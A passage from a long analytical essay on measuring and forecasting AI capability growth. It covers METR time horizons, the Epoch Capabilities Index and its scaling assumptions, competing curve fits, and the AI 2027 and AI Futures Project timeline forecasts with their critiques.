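Errors that affect only the newest models distort the trend more, especially when the trend line starts late. Barry found that noise in the human times had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower the last few points and flatten the end of the line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, the horizon doubled roughly every 3.1 months over that year. If it was 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest figure in the table, the doubling time was roughly 4.5 months, which is a smaller speed-up but still much faster than one doubling every seven months.

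That calculation does not cover systematic errors in estimated task times. Kwa passes on a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks lack measured human times. If METR's experts consistently overestimate or underestimate those times, the acceleration in 2025 could be larger or smaller than it looks. METR could settle this by timing more people on long tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at Berkeley, question a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve and found that it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's set is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one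 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases that look identical on METR's chart.

To check that this wasn't just a looser fit to the same data, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two models beat a simpler logistic model on all twelve accuracy measures they tried. Most of the improvement was in predictions for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The results should make analysts cautious about how fast horizons grew while the leading AI models were crossing the flat stretch, but they barely change the latest figures.

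The finding matters more for extrapolation, because the steady relationship between time and difficulty may not continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty hardly rises between one week and one month, horizons could jump from a week to a month within a few releases. Horizons could also stall if difficulty rises steeply over that range, even while models keep improving at the same pace.

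### From METR's tasks to other work

The most robust result is the growth trend on METR's own kind of task, self-contained software and research problems with a clear test of success. The 50% horizon on these tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months in the later part of that period and since. Claims about the exact horizon of a leading model are much weaker, as are claims that apply these numbers to other kinds of work.

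Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, in Transformer, largely objects to that last step. People who share the chart suggest, often explicitly, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Witkin thinks the tasks are too unrealistic to support that claim. METR's own studies support part of this objection. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic scorer. Kwa adds that METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. But Kwa argues that the project set out to estimate the long-run rate, and that the data are good enough for that.

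METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the trend appears elsewhere by applying a similar method to other benchmarks. It found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Each benchmark was noisy, but together they suggested a trend like the original one. However, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI model to look at a computer screen and operate it. That is a gap of five to seven doublings, or roughly two to four years if both kinds of work improve at the same rate, doubling every four to seven months.

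The time-horizon measure hardly works in some settings. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent proxy for hours of work, and Kwa doesn't know why it didn't correlate with success.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that even the growth rate is specific to benchmarks, based on newer figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI models used for work inside the two companies. An extrapolation of METR's chart put the 80% horizon of the leading models at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares similar models, the ratios are 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly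 from June to October than the extrapolation.

This comparison is weak partly because the 26.7 hours is converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR, and METR's own numbers are least reliable at the 80% success rate. Four months at one company is also a short record for judging a growth rate. But even if the conversion were three times too high, the like-for-like gap would still be more than tenfold. Anyone who uses METR's chart to predict what AI will do inside a company has to explain that gap.

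METR's recent tests point to one possible explanation. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two more tests of this sort from the November update. In one, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

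Developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. METR's original tasks also had to have checkable answers so that METR could score thousands of runs. The chart may therefore track the kind of work on which AI is improving fastest. A month-long project usually involves deciding what is worth doing and working with other people. METR has no tasks in which an AI model goes back and forth with a person. According to Kwa, it is not settled whether a years-long horizon would mean doing a project with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone.

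## What benchmark scores and capability indexes assume about their scale

METR reports its results in hours and minutes, but most other evidence about AI capability is reported as the percentage of a benchmark's questions that a model gets right. That percentage accurately records the model's answers, but it can't show by itself whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

### Why percentages mislead about speed

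Every test has a floor. On a hard test, weak models all score about zero, even if their abilities differ widely. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, where GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% although GPT-2 was much better. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, because a model can guess. The ceiling is 100%, or slightly lower if some of the official answers are wrong. Questions are also rarely spread evenly by difficulty. If 30 out of 100 are about equally hard, a slightly better model may get all 30 right, and the chart shows a sudden jump.

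Suppose a developer releases four models a year apart and runs each of them on an easy test and a hard one.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the easy test | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Score on the hard test | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| Odds of a right answer, easy test | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 |
| Natural logarithm of those odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The same four models gain 23, 15 and 7 percentage points in successive years on the easy test, which looks like a slowdown, and 3, 7 and 15 points on the hard test, which looks like an acceleration. On both tests, the odds of a right answer grow exponentially, and the logarithm of those odds rises by exactly one a year. To say which picture is right, an analyst needs a reason from outside the scores to believe that equal steps on one of these scales are equal steps in ability.

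### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the logarithm of the odds. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, using item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Its central equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, with the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Raising a model's capability from 140 to 150 lifts its expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index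 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

A program estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores. Suppose some older models took tests 1 and 2, and some newer models took tests 2 and 3. The older models' results show how much harder test 2 is than test 1, and the newer models' results show how much harder test 3 is than test 2. This puts all three tests on one scale, although no model took them all. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

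The zero and the unit of the scale are conventions. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference matters. Halving every C and D and doubling every slope also leaves them unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the zero and the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Ho and colleagues' original version, the same two models scored 1.81 and 2.65. GPT-5's score is therefore 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on one scale and 46% higher on the other, but neither percentage is meaningful because both depend on where the zero is set.

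Ratios between gaps stay the same under a different scaling convention. On Epoch AI's figures, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, so the gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5 is 62% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, wherever the zero is. But that ratio depends on the link function σ, which turns differences in capability into scores and is assumed to be S-shaped. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data just as well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.868 against 0.864. On the straight line, a rise in score from 50% to 73% represents about three times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%, while on the S-curve the two gains are equal. The data largely determine the order of the models, but the sizes of the gaps also depend on the choice of link function.

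### The top scores and the trend

The 11 November 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top.

The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The best models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. Fable 5.2 is well above the trend. It scored 11.5 points more than Fable 5 had five months earlier, a gain that would take about ten months at 14 points a year. But one release is weak evidence of a new trend, and individual scores are uncertain. Fable 5's 90% interval ran from 159 to 166, a range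 equal to nearly six months of progress at the same rate. Old scores can also shift a little whenever Epoch AI refits the index with new data.

How much progress sped up in 2024 depends on where the series is split. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI split it at April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. Ho and colleagues also found a break that spring, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the doubling they required to declare an acceleration. However, on simulated data in which progress never sped up, their method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A comparison that Epoch AI published in April 2026 provides better evidence. Progress sped up on three of its four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests) but not on WeirdML.

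### Lewis's objection

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of this evidence can establish an acceleration in capability itself, because no existing measure has equal intervals. A degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer's scale. An AI test result is a proxy for the ability being tested, which is itself a proxy for what people mean by capability. Even if these connections are loose, the results can still rank systems. Similarly, if one pupil scores 6 out of 10 in maths and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the first is 50% better. Lewis thinks many claims about the speed of AI progress make much the same mistake.

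Lewis regards the choice of link function as a fairly minor problem, since a different curve would change small gaps but not the broad picture. The larger problem is how tests get into the index. Benchmark designers want tests that separate current models, because a test that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists "unsaturated" among the qualities it looks for. As models improve, the tests used to measure them therefore change too. If AI progress were slowing while designers produced tests that separated models more and more finely, each small improvement would raise scores a lot, and progress could look steady.

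The index can guard against this by fitting a steeper slope to the newer tests. This works only if every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape, apart from its position and steepness. Lewis points out that without that assumption, the results determine the models' order but not the distances between them.

Lewis suspects that changing tests explain at least some of the 2024 acceleration. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are their strengths. Lewis re-ran Epoch AI's code and found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or twice as steep when the fit omits a term that holds slopes down. WeirdML, a single benchmark and therefore unaffected by a changing mix of tests, shows no acceleration. METR's time horizon does, but its test set combines very short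 tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply, and the leading models progressed from the short tasks to the longer ones at around the same time. If so, the time horizon and Epoch's index share a flaw, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

This explanation is plausible, but Lewis admits it is far from conclusive. Steeper slopes would also appear if the newer tests really do separate models more finely and the index correctly allows for it. For WeirdML, Epoch AI offers another explanation, which is that developers haven't been training models to work with only five attempts and no outside tools, as the test requires. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

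The distortion would have to be large to explain the whole acceleration. For progress to have continued at the old rate, each index point gained since September 2024 would have to represent only 43% as much capability as a point gained by the older kind of model. Because the index divides a change in log-odds by the slope, the fit would have to have understated the newer tests' slopes by a factor of about 2.3 relative to the older ones. Lewis hasn't shown an error of that size, and a smaller one would explain only part of the acceleration. Ho and colleagues haven't ruled out an error of that size either. They dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and got growth rates mostly within about 20% of the original, which is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the result. But a drift that affects most new benchmarks would be present in nearly every random selection, so this test would probably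 miss it.

### What a ranking is enough for

Many common claims about AI progress don't need equal intervals at all.

| Claim | What the scale must provide |
|---|---|
| o1 is more capable than GPT-4.5 | A ranking |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about four months behind the leading model | A ranking and release dates |
| Progress more than doubled in speed in 2024 | Equal intervals |
| A straight line through past scores gives the level in 2030 | Equal intervals |
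| GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Equal intervals and a true zero |

Kimi K3 scored 157 when the Chinese company Moonshot released it in July 2026. The first model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change both scores but not their order, so the lag is just over four months on any version of the index. Rescaling also wouldn't change the date on which a model first beats a given reference model. Many questions about competition or regulation can be answered with only these lags and dates.

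A ranking is enough to settle part of the argument about 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning, came out two months later and scored 137.6, and the two 90% intervals don't overlap. So reasoning models did pull ahead, whatever the right scale is. How much faster progress became afterwards depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which a ranking doesn't measure.

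Plotting ranks instead of scores would be a mistake. Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between the two, so the charts would look similar, but a chart of ranks depends on how often companies release models. If a company split one large improvement into 100 small releases, progress would appear to speed up. Lewis also accepts that people can compare very unequal gaps without a proper scale. No one needs an index to see that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland. Similarly, it is safe to say that AI improved more between GPT-2 and GPT-5 than between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

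### Judging an index by its predictions

A defender of the index can reply that requiring a true interval scale is too strict, and that a measure is useful if it predicts things people care about. Ho and colleagues tested their index against METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Epoch AI says that when the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure of about four months.

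That success justifies using the index to guess how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken, but it doesn't show that the intervals are equal. If Epoch AI squared every score and refitted the curve that links scores to horizons, the predictions would be just as good. Epoch AI claims that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but people's impressions have not always matched the index. Lewis recounts that an earlier version made the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, when many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that sparse data on older models might be to blame, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that jump less striking. Lewis takes the simpler view that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions and were never going to match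 anyone's impressions.

METR's tasks are also quite similar to the benchmarks in the index, so predicting results on them is a fairly easy test. Ordinary work is a harder test. Hong reports that Epoch AI gave some of its own work tasks to six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A record score evidently doesn't guarantee acceptable work. But as with a test on which everyone scores zero, the failures alone can't show whether models with higher index scores came closer. Lewis accepts that a measure can be validated by how well it predicts outcomes, as football statistics are when they predict wins, and thinks economic indicators are probably the least bad summary of AI progress because people care about them directly.

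### Reporting each domain separately

A single index score also hides differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and some did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not use a common scale. The institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems and reports results in units suited to each domain. In cybersecurity, it sorts tasks by the human experience they require. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% by 2025. Also in 2025, a model first completed tasks that usually require ten years' experience. For laboratory protocols, the institute uses a 10-point rubric, where a score below 5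 means an essential component is missing. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute confirmed some of them in a laboratory. The institute says the report "should not be read as a forecast".

These units are much easier to interpret than index points, since a reader can understand that a protocol works without knowing what a link function is. But we can't tell from such results whether AI is improving faster in cybersecurity or in biology, because a harder class of hacking task and an extra point on a rubric have no common measure. The scores also still have floors and ceilings. The institute reports scores on its science questions relative to those of human experts, who get 38% right in biology and 48% in chemistry. A perfect score would therefore be 163% above the experts in biology but only 108% above them in chemistry, so the chemistry curve must level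 off lower even if models become equally good at both.

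## Curves that fit the same past and predict different futures

Analysts who agree on every measured time horizon still have to choose a curve to project future ones. On an exponential curve, horizons double at regular intervals. On a superexponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. A saturating curve, or S-curve, climbs steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. All three can pass close to the same past data, so a projected date may depend more on the chosen curve than on METR's measurements.

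### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

The standard S-curve, the logistic, is

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here h is the horizon at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and m is the midpoint, when the horizon reaches half of L. Long before the midpoint, e^(−k(t − m)) is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 then changes almost nothing and leaves

h(t) ≈ L × e^(k(t − m))

which is an exponential. Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives exactly 1 − h/L, so a curve at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential, and a curve at half its ceiling is 50% below.

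If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, a horizon of 12 hours would be 1.2% below the exponential, or about nine minutes. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is far too wide to reveal a gap that small. The gap would reach a factor of two only when the horizon was 500 hours, half the ceiling. With a four-month doubling time, the curve would go from 10% below the exponential to 50% below it in about 13 months, so the data would give little warning of a plateau.

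The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early data. METR's original analysis included an S-curve that bent far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, already in the past. Its program minimised squared errors measured in minutes, so a 10% miss on GPT-5 counted for far more than a complete miss on GPT-2, and the last few models largely determined the curve.

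That particular curve failed almost at once. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve typically misses its data points by only about five minutes, so its ceiling can't be much above five hours. Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval is slightly above five hours.

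Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and did not offer the curve as a forecast. Their more durable argument is that a long exponential can be a series of S-curves multiplied together. In their account, gains from larger models and more data levelled off, and reasoning training then drove further growth. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its parts' growth rates, so with three such technologies, the overall rate falls by about a third of its original value as each one matures. Growth stays fast only if new technologies keep arriving. The argument is hard to test, because someone who accepts it can attribute any continued growth to a new technology.

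### Four shapes, one record

Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) compares several curve shapes. Moss uses item response theory, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, and assumes that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of human completion time, with some random variation between tasks of the same length. Linear growth in ability therefore means exponential growth in the length, in hours, of the tasks a model can complete.

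The four trends fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about six points, which Moss treats as a tie. The table gives Moss's average dates for reaching each horizon at 50% success, with 95% credible intervals.

| Trend in ability | Behaviour of horizons | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Fixed doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
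| Power law | Doubling time shrinks | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | Doubling time shrinks faster | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Growth levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

According to Moss, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats the 125-year horizon as a possible level at which AI could fully automate coding. The three curves without a ceiling give dates that differ by up to ten months for the one-month horizon and up to 31 months for the 125-year horizon. The bigger disagreement is over whether there is a nearby ceiling, which the fit to past data can't settle.

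The power law allowed for growth either faster or slower than exponential, but the fit favoured faster growth and the data gave no support to slower growth. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date barely differed from the one assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that METR has results going back to 2019, which some of these curves would probably fit badly. Moss refitted the curves to the full record and found that their scores were still close. The older models add a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well. Moss's intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

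Changing the required success rate can matter as much as changing the curve. The linear trend puts a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 for a task of typical difficulty, but in October 2030 for a task picked at random.

### From 16 hours to a working month

METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it had in May 2026, which makes 16 hours a reasonable starting point for an extrapolation. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

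log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

If the leading models had 16-hour horizons in May 2026, they would take about 12 months to reach a horizon of one working month at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 24 months at the older doubling time of seven months. They would therefore get there in the spring of either 2027 or 2028.

The next table adds a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. It also adds a 125-year horizon, counting 2,004 working hours as a year.

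| Target, starting from 16 hours | Doublings | Fixed at 7 months | Fixed at 3.6 months | Starting at 3.6 months, 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 125 years | 13.9 | 98 months | 50 months | 28 months |

The current doubling time strongly affects the predicted date for reaching a one-month horizon, while assuming superexponential growth moves that date only about a month earlier. For a 125-year horizon, the same assumption moves the date almost two years earlier. People arguing about month-long projects should therefore focus mostly on the current doubling time, but people arguing about the full automation of coding have to address the shape of the curve.

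METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), did the same calculation from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a one-month horizon would take eight doublings of 218 days each, or 4.8 years, putting the date in autumn 2029. The newer date is at least a year earlier, even at the seven-month rate, because horizons grew faster than that between the two starting points.

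### What the calendar stands in for

AI models improve because developers add compute, data and research, not because time passes. The date is a convenient substitute for those inputs while they grow steadily. If their growth changes, a curve that plots capability against time may predict badly even if the relationship between inputs and capability stays the same.

Whitfill and colleagues put one of the inputs into the projection explicitly. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency improves through experiments, which need compute too, and further improvements get harder to find. In the long run, efficiency then grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute, and if training and experiments take constant shares of the total,

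growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

The constant c comes from past data. The growth rates are logarithmic, so halving growth of 4x a year gives 2x a year. Halving compute growth would stretch a seven-month doubling time to 14 months, and at that rate going from 16 hours to a month would take 47 months.

OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending imply that compute will keep growing at roughly its past pace until about 2028 and then slow. A simple extrapolation puts the one-month horizon at 50% success in 2029, but the projected slowdown moves it to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require comes after the slowdown.

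As a test, they looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained by nearly the same methods. If their model is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for sizes that used compute inefficiently. They don't consider this decisive, partly because the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They also inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks.

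The projection depends on two larger assumptions. One is that compute, rather than researchers or AI doing research, limits algorithmic progress. The other is that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Horizons have since been doubling about every four months, without a matching jump in the growth of compute, so either c has changed or something else is contributing. The faster pace also weakens the case for the projected delay, because at 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would reach a month in 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins.

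*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay written after METR's January 2026 update, gives a reason to expect the older pace to return. It attributes much of the speed-up in 2024 and 2025 to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand very quickly because it began as a tiny part of their compute. If a developer uses 99 units of compute for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold adds only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase adds 83%, and a third makes the total five and a half times as large. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as compute overall.

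On this view, two years of doubling every 3.5 months produced horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have. Models would keep that gain, but from 2026 or 2027 horizons would again double every seven months. An analyst who accepts this would add a one-off jump to the old trend rather than extend the recent slope. A commenter on the essay saw an early sign of the slowdown in the 80% horizons, which seemed to return to their former slope after OpenAI's o3. However, the 80% horizons are less robust than the 50% horizons, which show no slowdown in METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time. The prediction could still come true in 2027.

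### The AI 2027 model

The best-known superexponential projection accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent during 2027, although none of its authors had that year as their median forecast. A supporting model estimated when AI could do the job of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person, a milestone called a superhuman coder.

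One version of the model starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gives about 40% probability each to an exponential and to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It then estimates when the horizon reaches the level needed for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, put that level at ten years, and the other at six weeks. A separate step moves the date earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research.

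In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the superexponential curve implies. The time needed for every doubling, however many there are, is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal points out that the curve could start at a nanosecond and still reach a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

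A formula that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation before then, as titotal accepts, and the model stops using the formula once the horizon reaches the threshold. The more damaging criticism is that the authors gave little justification for the 10% figure, which strongly affects the result, and included no uncertainty about it.

They did have arguments for some kind of upward bend. One was that going from week-long tasks to year-long ones may require only half as much new skill as going from an hour to a week. titotal doubts this, because people can often get through a week's work by following tutorials, while a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience. METR's data don't clearly support their argument either, since the steady rise in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found covers only tasks shorter than a working week.

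Another argument, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) repeats, is that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length. Its horizon would be infinite, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. This argument may well be right, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is.

AI 2027 also cited the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, which titotal considers weak evidence for this particular curve. If 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, METR's latest figure illustrates why, because it fits both the AI 2027 curve and a constant doubling time of 3.6 months almost perfectly. Over the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026, horizons double 5.2 times on the AI 2027 curve, before any allowance for faster research, and 5.3 times at the constant rate. Over the following year, however, the constant rate multiplies horizons by 10 and the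 AI 2027 curve by nearly 60.

The authors promised in their reply to correct most of the mistakes titotal had found, and they paid a $500 bounty. They maintained that the main conclusion stood and that publishing an imperfect model was worthwhile because it let others see and criticise their reasoning.

### One parameter, two decades

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a replacement model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model did. The new model forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, meaning AI that a company would choose to keep over its entire staff of human programmers. The group said the later date came mostly from changes in how it modelled AI's contribution to research, and less from new evidence.

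One of the model's 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. A value of 1 makes the relationship between horizons and effective compute exponential, and lower values make it superexponential. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The size of the effect depends on the other settings. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, an exponential relationship gives 2035.

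Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate this parameter. Kwa's simpler model has eight parameters and leaves out both time horizons and their superexponential growth. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is 2032. Kwa describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses", but no single guess shifts the result by two decades.

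In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he required from three years to one, after being impressed by Opus 4.6. At a four-month doubling time, lowering the threshold moves the forecast about six months earlier.

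By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that people "strongly disagree" about how superexponential the trend is, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They added projections based on company revenue and on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x and that the excess over 1x doubled every five months. He guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and would put the automated coder in May 2028.

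All three methods produced similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But each forecaster chose the inputs to all three methods, and the longer text of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. After further adjustments, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

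The next revision came less than three months later, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's help alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, there was less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. If nobody deliberately slows development, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder.

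Lifland and colleagues supported the new date with several simple extrapolations, whose results also depend on the choice of curve. Extending employees' reports of uplift exponentially gives mid-2028. Allowing each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to add more uplift than the last gives December 2027, or July 2027 if they assume AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. METR is also unsure of its estimate and would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

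### Misses in both directions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Someone who saw only this shortfall might reasonably have concluded that forecasters should stick to the long-run trend and distrust signs of acceleration.

Cotra's forecasting in January 2026 shows the danger of that rule. She forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, which looked too low within two months. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February, and ten more months of growth would bring that to 32 hours at the old seven-month doubling time or 68 hours at a four-month doubling time. Her forecast could still prove right if measurement error made the February estimate too high. Starting from the bottom of the estimate's interval,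 the same calculations give 14 and 30 hours.

Cotra now guesses that the figure will be over 100 hours. She suspects that the time horizon may stop meaning much beyond a few weeks, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide the work among themselves, they might make steady progress on projects of any size. That would be a concrete mechanism for the superexponential curve. Cotra doubts that dividing the work this way will fully succeed, because splitting up a six-month project well enough for workers who lack the wider context might itself take two months.

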